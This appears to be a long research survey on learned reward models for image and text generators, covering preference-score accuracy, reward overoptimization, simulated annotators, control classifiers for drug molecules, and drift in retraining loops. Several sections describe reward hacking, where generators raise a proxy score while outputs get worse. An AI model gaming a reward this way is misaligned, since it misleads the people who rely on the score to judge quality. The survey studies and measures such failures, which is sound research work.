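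Scores do better at ranking generators than at predicting single choices. Kirstain and colleagues used about 14,000 user choices among images from 45 generator settings to give each setting an Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses. These ratings correlated at 0.79 with ratings calculated from PickScore's predictions, compared with 0.67 for HPS, 0.49 for ImageReward and 0.31 for CLIP.

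In a smaller test, people ranked images from nine generator settings. Ranking the settings by FID, the measure of quality in several of the retraining experiments, gave nearly the opposite order, with a correlation of −0.90. Kirstain and colleagues suspect that people like vivid images, which differ from the ordinary photographs that FID uses for comparison. FID could therefore worsen in a retraining loop even as users like the images more.

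The researchers also used the scores to select images. They generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts, varying the wording with phrases such as "award-winning, professional", and took the top-ranked image under each score. People preferred the image selected by PickScore to the one selected by the aesthetic predictor in 85% of comparisons. They preferred it to an image drawn at random from the same 100 in 82%, so selecting by aesthetic score may have been no better than selecting at random. One likely reason is that the predictor does not use the prompt. CLIP rated the image selected by PickScore as a better match to the prompt in 90.5% of cases.

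### Newer models and newer images

*HPSv3* (2025) introduces a preference model of the same name and reports how accurately older scores predict human choices in several datasets. The aesthetic predictor's accuracy ranges from 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic and 59.9% on the new HPDv3 to 76.8% on HPDv2, where it beats both CLIP and ImageReward. HPDv2 may contain more pairs with an obvious difference in quality, since every preference model in the comparison also does best there. If so, a score can help separate good images from bad ones but be of little use for choosing between two decent ones.

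According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), HPSv3 builds on a vision-language model with seven billion parameters and learned from about a million human choices, twice as many as PickScore. Yet it reaches 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic, only 2.3 points above PickScore.

The raters behind these models also vary widely. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) lists about 5,000 users for the later version of Pick-a-Pic, but only 57 people for the 798,000 choices in HPDv2. ImageReward's raters followed written criteria, such as how well the image fits the prompt, instead of picking what they liked. *Arena-T2I Hard* calls these raters experts, while Kirstain and colleagues call them crowd workers.

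Maerten and colleagues tested several scores on images from Flux 2 and Nano Banana, two much newer generators. They had people rate 5,077 images one at a time on a slider, and collected about 15 ratings per image. They then checked how often each score predicted which of two images a person had rated higher, using people whose ratings were not used in training.

| Score | Individual ratings | Average ratings |
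|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| ImageReward | 59.8% | 57.6% |
| HPSv3 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| PAM∃LA, the researchers' own personalized model | 66.3% | 68.0% |

Here the aesthetic predictor performs barely better than chance, even though it rates single images on a scale, as the raters did, and its lack of access to the prompt should have mattered less. Its training images are probably too old to help distinguish between images that are all fairly polished. Researchers still use it. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on a family of generative models, includes it as a measure of general visual appeal, alongside HPSv3. The developers also entered their image model in a public vote, which is much better evidence that people like the images. The model came fourth overall and first among models with downloadable weights.

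### Shared and individual taste

Even the best possible preference model will mispredict some choices if it gives everyone the same answer and users disagree. Suppose ten users each see the same four pairs of images. They all agree on the first pair, split 7 to 3 on the second, 6 to 4 on the third and 5 to 5 on the fourth. A shared reward gives each image a single score, so it can correctly predict at most 28 of the 40 choices (70%), by favoring the majority's choice in each pair. More data cannot raise this limit, but a separate reward for each user could in principle predict all 40.

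Pooling the choices also hides the reason for a split. For the second pair, a preference model trained with the choice rule learns a reward gap of ln(7/3), or 0.85. It would learn the same gap if all ten users were undecided and each had a 70% chance of picking the first image. Pick-a-Pic's test set can't separate the two cases, because it contains only one user's choice for each prompt.

Psychologists separate shared taste from private taste by asking people to rate the same images twice. In Leder, Goller and colleagues' *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), 95 women rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, then rated them again a week later. About half rated by their own taste, and the others guessed what people in general would like. The researchers split the variance in the ratings into a shared part (some images are more popular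 than others), a private part (particular people consistently like particular images) and a remainder that includes inconsistency. Private taste made up about 75% of taste in abstract art and 40% in faces.

These variances give a rough ceiling for any reward. If ratings follow a normal distribution and we draw pairs at random, a reward that captures variance v out of a total V predicts which image a person rates higher with probability

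½ + arcsin(√(v/V))/π

The next table applies this to the raters who used their own taste. It leaves out how generous each rater was because that affects both images in a pair equally.

| | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variance | 0.460 | 1.179 |
| Private variance | 1.342 | 0.677 |
| Remaining variance | 0.653 | 0.480 |
| Ceiling for one reward for everyone | 64% | 75% |
| Ceiling for a separate reward for each person | 83% | 85% |

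The raters were mostly psychology students in Vienna, so the exact figures won't apply to the users of an image generator, but the difference in agreement between types of image seems to be general. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, in *Beautiful nature* (2018), summarises a study in which people agreed most about faces, then about natural landscapes, and very little about architecture or art. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* also describes much less agreement about abstract images than about faces and landscapes. A single reward should therefore work better for portraits than for a Midjourney user's four images of bathrooms.

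Average ratings can be very stable even when individuals disagree. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* repeatedly split a large group of raters in half and found that the two halves' average beauty ratings had a correlation of 0.976, although the ratings of any two people had an average correlation of only 0.40. Individual tastes largely cancel out over thousands of choices, which helps explain why PickScore can rank generators well while mispredicting three in ten individual choices. Researchers can therefore use a shared reward to find out which of two generators is more popular, even if it would poorly predict what any one user will keep.

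HPSv3 also misses much of what people's preferences have in common. On Maerten and colleagues' images, it picks the image with the higher average rating in only 67.7% of pairs. Near-ties add to the errors, since someone who rates two images 61 and 62 may have no real preference between them. When the researchers excluded pairs with close ratings, the accuracy of their personalized model rose to nearly 80%.

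Learning an individual's taste is also hard. Maerten and colleagues collected pairs on which users disagreed, and expected a shared reward to be right on 50% of them. Their personalized model was right on 61.4% for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people, whose taste it had to infer from a few ratings.

*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward for each of the 631 Pick-a-Pic users who made the most choices, and tests each reward on 50 held-out choices. The paper also runs a toy experiment on Pick-a-Pic images that replaces the users' choices with a formula. A results table can therefore name a human dataset even when the preferences did not come from people.

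### Training image models on the scores

Researchers soon began to use these scores as training targets. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes an early method, DDPO (Black and colleagues, 2023), which trained diffusion models by reinforcement learning. One of its rewards was the aesthetic predictor's score, and another measured how closely an automatic description of the image matched the prompt. A different method, DRaFT, adjusts an image model directly along the reward's gradient. Its developers reported that training sometimes made images less diverse and gave them visual patterns specific to the reward.

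*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in image generation as a rise in reward while people judge the images to be worse. Hong and colleagues looked for it by training a small image model, Janus-Pro-1B, on the second version of HPS. The HPS reward and the aesthetic score both rose, but the images became oversaturated and matched their prompts less well on several automatic measures. Many also contained impossible structures, such as duplicated limbs or a human body merging into a bear's head. After about 1,200 training steps, the measures began to collapse. The trained model still scored higher than the original on a separate benchmark for realism, consistency and aesthetics.

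To test whether the scores penalise such errors, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, where human judges had found visible errors in only one image of each pair. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 68% of pairs, counting ties as half, and HPS did so in 53%. The aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%, so it scored the flawed image higher more often, by a margin that chance would not easily explain with 202 pairs. Training a generator on the aesthetic score would therefore do little to prevent such errors.

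Maerten and colleagues collected human ratings, which most work on reward hacking lacks. They optimised the prompt and left the image model unchanged. In each of up to five rounds, a language model wrote 20 variations of the prompt, an image model drew them, and the researchers used a reward to select the best as the starting point for the next round. People then made 7,650 comparisons of the final images with each other and with the image from the original prompt. The last column converts the Elo scores into win rates, assuming the usual scale.

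| Image | Elo score | Implied win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the viewer's own taste | 1065 | 57% |
| Optimised for someone else's taste | 1038 | 53% |
| Original prompt | 1016 | – |
| Optimised for HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Optimised for Q-Align, a model that rates image quality | 922 | 37% |

The study covered only 18 prompts, and the examples in the paper are mostly of rooms full of plants, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Its result also appears to conflict with an earlier one from Kirstain and colleagues, who also used a shared preference model to select from 100 images per prompt. People preferred the selected image to an ordinary image from the original prompt 71% of the time. The results may differ because Kirstain and colleagues used a fixed set of phrases, whereas Maerten and colleagues' prompts could move further from the original in each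 round. Image generators had also improved since the earlier study, which left fewer bad images to filter out. Neither group tested these explanations.

On existing images, HPSv3 was almost as accurate as the personalized model, at 64.3% against 66.3%. Yet optimising for HPSv3 made images less popular than the originals, while optimising for the personalized model made them more popular. Accuracy on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to the results of optimising a generator for the highest score, because optimisation produces images unlike those in the accuracy test.

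## Checking a reward against a second judge

Researchers need a second judge to find out how optimising for a reward changes a model's outputs. Welbl and colleagues used human raters for detoxified text, and Maerten and colleagues used them for images, but human ratings are expensive. Researchers have tried several cheaper checks, and the errors each one catches depend on what its judge has in common with the reward.

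### A gold reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure how far a language model can optimise for a learned reward before its answers get worse. This would have required too many human labels, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as the winner. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.

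The researchers optimised a language model for the score of one small model, the proxy, and tracked the gold score along the way. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

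best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The starting model's average score is 0, and the constants a and b (α and β in the paper) depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so once a and b are known, the gold score depends only on n. The gold score peaks at a²/(4b) when d, the square root of the KL divergence, equals a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which best-of-n reaches with about 147 answers per question.

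| Answers per question | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to results they had already seen.

Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise follow normal distributions. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly means choosing answers whose noise happens to be high. If the noise varies as much as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and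 colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers that are unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy trained on ordinary answers may learn that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

Larger proxies and more labels both improved gold scores. At a given divergence, a KL penalty during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a method could look better on a plot of reward against divergence, like those in the film-review experiments, without being better at what the reward is supposed to represent.

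The gold model is itself a stand-in for human preference. One example in the paper is the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge" (gold score 0.48), and with n = 30,000 it selected an answer about potholes (0.55). The gold model scored the pothole answer above the correct one, a sponge. This is only one question, but the experiment could not have counted the result as a mistake, because it treats the gold score as the truth. It can detect where a proxy differs from the gold model, but not where both differ from people's preferences. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

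Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of labelled comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. This score grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(ln M). Raising √(ln M) from 2.5 to 3 means increasing M from about 520 to 8,100, and raising it to 3.5 requires about 209,000 comparisons.

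Their explanation treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. If the gold scores of answers follow a normal distribution, the best of N answers is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average when N is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the labels can't identify an answer better than the best of those. A model with a given KL divergence can gain at most √(2 · KL) standard deviations. The lower of the two limits applies, so extra divergence is useful only if there are enough labels to guide it.

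The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, ln M explained 99.0% of the variance and √(ln M) explained 99.2%, but ln M fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. Growth in proportion to M or √M fit much worse in every setting. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work, so their replication supports the pattern among reward models but doesn't show that it holds for people.

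### Simulated annotators

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator for comparing training methods, in which language models such as GPT-4 replace crowdworkers. Its 13 simulated annotators use different models, prompts and examples. To imitate people's inconsistency, the simulator also flips 25% of the labels used for training. Without those flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker.

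The main test was whether the simulator would lead researchers to choose the same training methods as human feedback would. The methods were run once with simulated labels and simulated judges, and most were run again with human labels and human judges. The judges compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The first three rows and the last two or three in such a comparison are often easy to order, so the order of the middle rows is the harder test.

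| Model or method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (existing model) | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT (existing model) | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (training on the best of n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples (the starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
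| Further training on the winning answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 (existing model) | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B (existing model) | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.98. A correlation this high is easier to get with the existing models included, because some are far better or worse than the rest. Among the six models that Dubois and colleagues trained, the correlation is 0.94, because one neighbouring pair swaps places. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders would match the human ranking at least that well, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

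The win rates themselves differ by up to 9 percentage points. Part of the reason is that four entries (PPO, best of 1,024, expert iteration and further training on the winning answers) have a different version in each column, one based on simulated labels and one on human labels. Errors by the judges also matter. If a judge reverses a random share f of its verdicts, a true win rate w becomes

w · (1 − 2f) + f

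With f = 25%, a win rate of 70% becomes 60%, and one of 55% becomes 52.5%. The scores move towards 50%, but their order stays the same. A ranking can therefore stay correct despite many mistakes on individual answers, as long as the mistakes don't favour particular systems.

Some of the simulated annotators' errors apparently depended on which system they were judging. They scored GPT-4 and ChatGPT about 9 points higher than people did, but the starting model about 8 points lower. Such shifts change the ranking only when they are larger than the gap between two systems. That happened with the two fine-tuned models: people preferred the one trained on 10,000 examples, while the simulated annotators preferred the one trained on 52,000. Both groups judged the same two models. PPO and ChatGPT also swapped places, but the simulated annotators and the people judged different PPO models.

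A simulator that ranks methods well also doesn't necessarily produce good models. When people judged the PPO model trained on simulated labels, it won 43% of comparisons, no better than the starting model's 44%, although the simulated judges had scored it as a 10-point gain. PPO was still the right method to choose, since it won 55% of comparisons when trained on human labels, but the researchers had to collect those labels to get that result.

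Dubois and colleagues found the same rise and fall as in the gold-model experiments when people supplied both the labels and the verdicts. Win rates first improved and then declined as the learned reward increased. The pool of simulated annotators reproduced this pattern, but a single GPT-4 annotator did not, even though it agreed with people about as often as the pool did. A researcher using the single GPT-4 annotator would have concluded that more optimisation was safe.

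Dubois and colleagues suspect GPT-4 was too consistent. One of its labels differed from the majority of three others about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people, and noisy labels produce a worse reward model. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues' gold model was perfectly consistent and its scores still fell. With GPT-4's labels, the fall may have started beyond the range Dubois and colleagues tested.

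Unlike the checks without people, this design can detect whether a stand-in leads to the wrong choice of method, but it can't detect a bias that the annotators and the simulator share. Both preferred longer answers, and picking the best of 16 answers raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. The researchers also selected the crowdworkers, keeping the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time.

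### Simulated users with different tastes

The annotators in *AlpacaFarm* vary, but the simulator combines their labels into one preference. *PersonalLLM* (2024) instead simulates many users with lasting differences. It takes ten existing reward models and gives each user a random set of weights:

user's score for x = w_1 · RM_1(x) + … + w_10 · RM_10(x)

Here RM_1(x) is the first model's score for answer x, and w_1 is the weight this user gives that score. Suppose there are only two reward models. The first scores answer A at 3 and answer B at 1, and the second scores them at 0 and 1. If the weights add up to 1, users who put more than a third of their weight on the first model prefer A, and the rest prefer B.

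*PersonalLLM* relies on reward models that are expected to agree about good and bad answers but differ over which of several good answers is best. This makes it a useful test of whether a training method can learn varied tastes from a few choices. But if all the weights on the models' scores are positive, no simulated user can prefer an answer that all ten models score lower. For example, if every model favors long answers, no simulated user will want short ones for their own sake.

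*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) offers some evidence that weighted sums of rewards can describe real people's preferences. Its method learns base rewards from data and estimates each person's weights from their choices. Real users preferred the resulting answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. This doesn't show that random weights on ten existing reward models produce a realistic population. To test that, researchers could fit the weights to real users' choices, check the predictions against those users' other choices, and compare the spread of fitted weights with the simulated one.

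### Control classifiers for drug molecules

Chemists also use classifier-derived rewards. They train a classifier on laboratory results to predict which molecules act on a particular protein, then use a generator to search for new molecules that the classifier rates as likely to be active. Errors that come from the classifier are easier to isolate here because the reward doesn't stand in for users' tastes.

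In 2019, Renz and colleagues designed a test of this kind, which Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe and reproduce. Renz and colleagues divided each of three datasets into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules, and trained three classifiers:

- The optimisation classifier learned from the first half and supplied the reward.
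- The model control learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

All three were random forests, which score a molecule by the share of their decision trees that classify it as active. If a molecule scores well only with the optimisation classifier, its score probably depends on an accident of the seed or the training data. With three generators, the optimisation score kept rising while the control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the classifier, and recommended stopping when the control scores stop rising.

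Langevin and colleagues tested whether the classifiers agreed on molecules that no generator had optimised. They held back a tenth of the molecules from all three classifiers and added close chemical variants to enlarge the sample. The classifiers already disagreed on these molecules. In one dataset, the molecules with the highest optimisation scores (0.5 to 0.6) had data-control scores below 0.2. This is the effect of noise that Gao and colleagues describe. The molecules that an imperfect classifier scores highest tend to be ones it overrates, so another classifier will usually score them lower.

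To see whether this could explain the original result, Langevin and colleagues matched each generated molecule with held-out molecules that had a similar optimisation score. They used the held-out molecules' control scores as the range to expect without exploitation, and the generated molecules' control scores did not fall below it. This undermines the original conclusion but doesn't prove the opposite, as Langevin and colleagues acknowledge. The three datasets contained only 40, 140 and 59 active molecules, so the classifiers had little to learn from.

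They then built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed on held-out molecules. For one, they paired similar molecules and put one of each pair in each half. For the other, they used more trees and stopped the trees from fitting individual molecules too closely. The large gap between optimisation and control scores disappeared in both tasks. However, they also started the generators from the held-out molecules instead of a broad chemical database, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better classifiers rather than a better starting point.

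Even then, many of the generated molecules were useless as drugs. One generator produced long chains of sulphur atoms and repeated rings that chemists would reject on sight. All three classifiers scored such molecules well because they had learned from similar data with the same chemical features. Control classifiers can therefore detect errors specific to one seed or sample, but not errors that come from the shared data or design. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* lists among the field's challenges that models may exploit unintended biases in a score and that the score may not capture what chemists want.

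The same control would be easy to add to the airplane experiment. A classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10 could supply the reward, and another trained on the other half could count the airplanes. Researchers should first measure how often the two disagree on photographs that neither was trained on, as Langevin and colleagues did. A much higher rate of disagreement on generated images would suggest that the loop had shifted the generator toward images the first classifier mislabels.

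### Retraining with an imperfect selector

Theorists have studied what happens when the next model trains on examples chosen by a selector that makes mistakes. They use tasks with known answers, so the correct answers can serve as the second judge. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), a generator labels examples as one of two classes and is sometimes wrong. A selector keeps correctly labeled examples with probability k_right and wrongly labeled ones with probability k_wrong, and a new model trains on the examples it keeps.

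If the generator's error rate is p, the selector keeps a share (1 − p) · k_right of all examples with correct labels and p · k_wrong with wrong ones. The correct labels outnumber the wrong ones when

p < k_right / (k_right + k_wrong)

Feng and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting with unlimited data, the new model makes the best possible predictions if the generator's error rate p is below a threshold that depends on the selector, and learns exactly the wrong answers if p is above it. If a selector keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, the threshold is 75%, so the new model can learn the right answers even from a generator that is wrong 70% of the time. Random selection gives a threshold of 50%.

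The threshold depends on how the selector treats this particular generator's mistakes. In an experiment on news summaries, Feng and colleagues generated summaries with Llama-2 and kept those that were most predictable to a language model. Selecting with Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as selecting at random. Selecting with Llama-2 itself worked better, partly because it favoured articles that were easy to learn from. A model that is good at a task is therefore not necessarily a good selector.

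Feng and colleagues studied only one round. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, asked what happens when selection continues. Their model estimates the coefficients θ of a linear equation from examples with inputs x and outcomes y. A verifier with its own idea of the coefficients, θ_c, accepts an example if

|y − x · θ_c| ≤ r · |x| + a fixed allowance for noise

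A smaller r makes the verifier stricter. If the model's estimate differs from θ_c, the verifier rejects more of the examples on the side away from θ_c, so the accepted examples move the next estimate towards θ_c. Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to θ_c if the number of accepted examples grows without limit, even if θ_c is not the true value. The verifier's strictness affects how quickly the estimate converges but not the value it converges to.

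An example with a single coefficient shows why early results can mislead. Suppose the true value is 10, the model starts at 8, and the verifier's value is 11. If each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the verifier's value, the estimate gets closer to the true value for five rounds, then moves away from it toward 11.

| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
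| 5 | 10.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10.68 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 10.97 | 0.97 |

A researcher who stopped after five rounds would think the verifier was almost perfect. A stricter verifier that closed two-fifths of the gap each round would come closest to the true value in round 2, then move past it to the same 11.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Feng and colleagues that an imperfect selector can lead to perfect predictions. But in their task the new model only has to classify each example correctly, and there is only one round of selection. The selector's bias may also show in their simulations with limited data, where training on about 10,000 examples chosen by their weakest selector gave better results than training on more.

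Yi and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits, starting with an image model trained on only 500 real examples. In each of 40 rounds, a classifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones selected the 10% of generated images it rated most realistic. With the best classifier, the FID improved to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker classifiers, image quality plateaued early or declined. Without selection, the images became much worse. These results fit the theory, but a plateau alone doesn't show that the model has converged to the kind of digit the classifier scores highest.

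They also made the classifier select the same share of every digit, because the easiest digits would otherwise have dominated the selection. Ferbach and colleagues saw this imbalance with the confidence reward, and fixed quotas prevented it without any real data. Quotas work here because everyone agrees that a set of digits should contain all ten, but for a picture service, someone would have to decide on the right mix.

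Yi and colleagues' news-summary test is less informative about biased selectors because its verifier had access to the reference answers. The verifier chose the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off.

*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that a model trained repeatedly on reward-filtered data improved at first and then declined when every round used the same amount of data. Increasing the amount each round generally gave steadier improvement. In the linear model of Yi and colleagues, more data removes random error but leaves the verifier's bias in place. The steadier results therefore suggest that random error caused at least part of the decline, and that a late decline isn't always due to the selector.

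Preferences have no answer key, so theory alone can't show how biased a particular selector is. But researchers could estimate the quantities in Feng and colleagues' threshold by asking people which of a model's outputs they would keep, then checking how often the selector keeps those and how often it keeps the rest. They would need to repeat this as the loop continues, because a selector that works well on the first model's outputs may work badly on the tenth's.

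## How the choice of reward changes findings about alignment and drift

A biased verifier pulled Yi and colleagues' linear model to the verifier's own answer, no matter how strict the verifier was. A reward similarly pulls a generator toward the outputs it scores highly, and anything the reward doesn't measure can disappear. Experiments with similar retraining loops can therefore reach different conclusions about alignment and drift simply because their rewards fail to measure different things.

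| Experiment | Reward or score | What it ignores | What measured success | Finding | Check with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Log odds of positive sentiment | Everything except tone | The same classifier, then labellers | Learning from simulated picks nearly matches training on the scores | Labellers preferred a human-trained model 77% of the time |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Probability of positive sentiment | Whether the film is any good | The same classifier | DPO beats PPO | On summaries, not on reviews |
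| Welbl and colleagues | Toxicity probability, mostly as a filter | Helpfulness, interest, style | A separate classifier and raters | Toxicity falls | Raters agreed, but most remaining high scores were false alarms |
| Kirstain and colleagues | LAION aesthetic score | The prompt | Real users' choices | Predicts no better than chance | The test itself |
| Ferbach and colleagues, airplanes | γ · π_0(x) | Everything except resemblance to an airplane | Apparently the same classifier | Airplanes take over | None |
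| Ferbach and colleagues, confidence | γ · largest π_i(x) | Which class it is, and whether anyone likes it | Apparently the same classifier | Classes become unequal | None |
| Wei and Zhang | 10 − I(x) | All differences within a class | The same reward | Flipping 20% of choices can reverse the drift | None |
| *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* | γ · π_i(x), one class per group | Everything except the group's class | Class counts and FID | More groups preserve more classes | None |
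| Wei and colleagues | τ · ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, with changing w | Most differences within a class | Class counts | Enough real data prevents a takeover | None |
| *When and How Human Curation Backfires* | Amount of warm or cool colour | What the picture shows | The same formula | More curation can reduce alignment | None |

The last experiment uses no classifier at all, so it helps to separate problems with classifiers from problems that any simple reward would cause.

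### Which outputs tie for the highest reward

Without real data, the loop that Ferbach and colleagues study converges to the starting distribution restricted to the highest-reward outputs. The final distribution therefore depends on which outputs tie for the top reward. Similarly, Wei and colleagues prove that when tastes are fixed, a mix of outputs stays the same from round to round if and only if every output in it has the same reward.

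Suppose a model starts with four kinds of images, and a classifier scores them like this:

| | Starting share | Hard label | Airplane probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jets in a clear sky | 6% | Airplane | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Biplanes | 3% | Airplane | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Airplanes at dusk | 1% | Airplane | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Frogs | 90% | Frog | 0.00 | 0.995 |

The same classifier can now produce four different end points:

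- If every image with the hard label "airplane" gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the model ends with 60% jets, 30% biplanes and 10% airplanes at dusk, the proportions it started with.
- If the reward is the airplane probability, only jets survive.
- If the reward is the airplane probability capped at 0.95, jets and biplanes tie, and the model ends with two-thirds jets and one-third biplanes.
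- If the reward is confidence, only frogs survive.

A short experiment might not reveal these differences. When the reward is the airplane probability, with γ = 5 and a very large K, airplanes make up more than 99% of the output after two rounds. The ratio of jets to biplanes grows by only about 10% per round, so it rises from 2 to 5.4 in ten rounds, and jets need 39 rounds to reach 99% of airplanes. A chart of class shares would show airplanes taking over quickly and then no change, even though biplanes were still disappearing.

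A hard label preserves variety within the winning class only if it selects the images directly, which it did not do in Wei and Zhang's experiment.

"Collapse" can therefore mean that nine classes have disappeared, or that one kind of airplane has replaced all the others. Researchers also use the variance of the reward to detect it, which can mislead in both directions. With the hard-label reward above, the variance falls to zero although the model still makes every kind of airplane it made at the start. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* proves the opposite kind of result for two groups with different favourites. If a share a of the output goes to group 1's favourites, the variance of each group's reward stays at or above

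a(1 − a) · (Δ − 2ε)²

where Δ is the gap between that group's highest reward and its reward for the other group's favourites, and ε is the tolerance that defines a favourite. With a = ½, Δ = 5 and negligible ε, the variance is at least 6.25. A model that made only two pictures, one airplane and one frog, would meet this bound as easily as a model that made thousands of each.

The same paper also measured variety within classes in its CIFAR-10 experiment and found values of 0.05 with one simulated group, 0.72 with two and 0.85 with five. The low value for one group fits the theory, because a probability reward keeps narrowing the winning class. But the theory doesn't explain why a second group would help so much. When one group likes airplanes and the other likes frogs, the airplane group still prefers some airplanes to others, and with many candidates it narrows that class about as quickly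 as it would alone. The extra variety may come from classes that neither group wanted but that had not yet disappeared. The researchers conclude that mixing rewards improves variety within each mode of the output as well as between modes, but their theorem guarantees variety within each group's favourites only if rewards are constant there, and class probabilities vary.

All of this assumes that the next model copies its training data exactly. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* cites earlier research in which rare outputs disappeared from models retrained on their own unselected outputs, so a loss of variety is not always due to the reward. Researchers could check whether the reward is responsible by running the same loop with outputs selected at random and comparing the results.

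### What determines the speed of drift

For a very large K and no real data, t rounds with multiplier γ have the same effect as one round with multiplier tγ, so the number of rounds alone does not show how strong the selection was. Ferbach and colleagues ran the airplane reward for ten rounds with γ = 5 (tγ = 50) and the confidence reward for twenty rounds with γ = 15 (tγ = 300). The confidence run thus had up to six times as much selection but still did not leave the model with a single class, probably because confidence varies much less between images than airplane probability does.

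Inconsistent notation makes such comparisons harder. Wei and colleagues multiply the reward by τ, so a larger τ makes simulated users more decisive. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* divides the reward by a temperature, also written τ, so a larger τ makes them less decisive.

The fraction of images kept also limits how much curation can increase a class's share. Suppose a model generates 50,000 images, of which 5,000 are airplanes, and users can keep each image only once. If they keep 25,000, including every airplane, the selection is only 20% airplanes. If they keep 2,500, all of them could be airplanes. In general, keeping a fraction f can multiply a class's share by at most 1/f. Separately, curation can never multiply a share by more than K, the number of candidates.

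| Experiment | Images or points generated and kept | Largest possible growth of a class's share through curation |
|---|---|---|
| Ferbach and colleagues, toy data | 10,000 → 5,000, from pairs | 2 times |
| Ferbach and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 → 2,500 | K times, and no more than 20 times if each image can be kept only once |
| *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 → 2,500, with repeats allowed by default | K times |
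| Wei and Zhang | 50,000 → 25,000 | 2 times, if each image can be kept only once |
| Wei and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 → 5,000 | 2 times, if each image can be kept only once |
| *When and How Human Curation Backfires* | Each kept image comes from K new candidates | K times |

Two experiments that both keep one image in twenty can therefore have different limits. When users can keep the same image more than once, a single airplane image could in principle fill much of the next training set if it kept appearing among the candidates.

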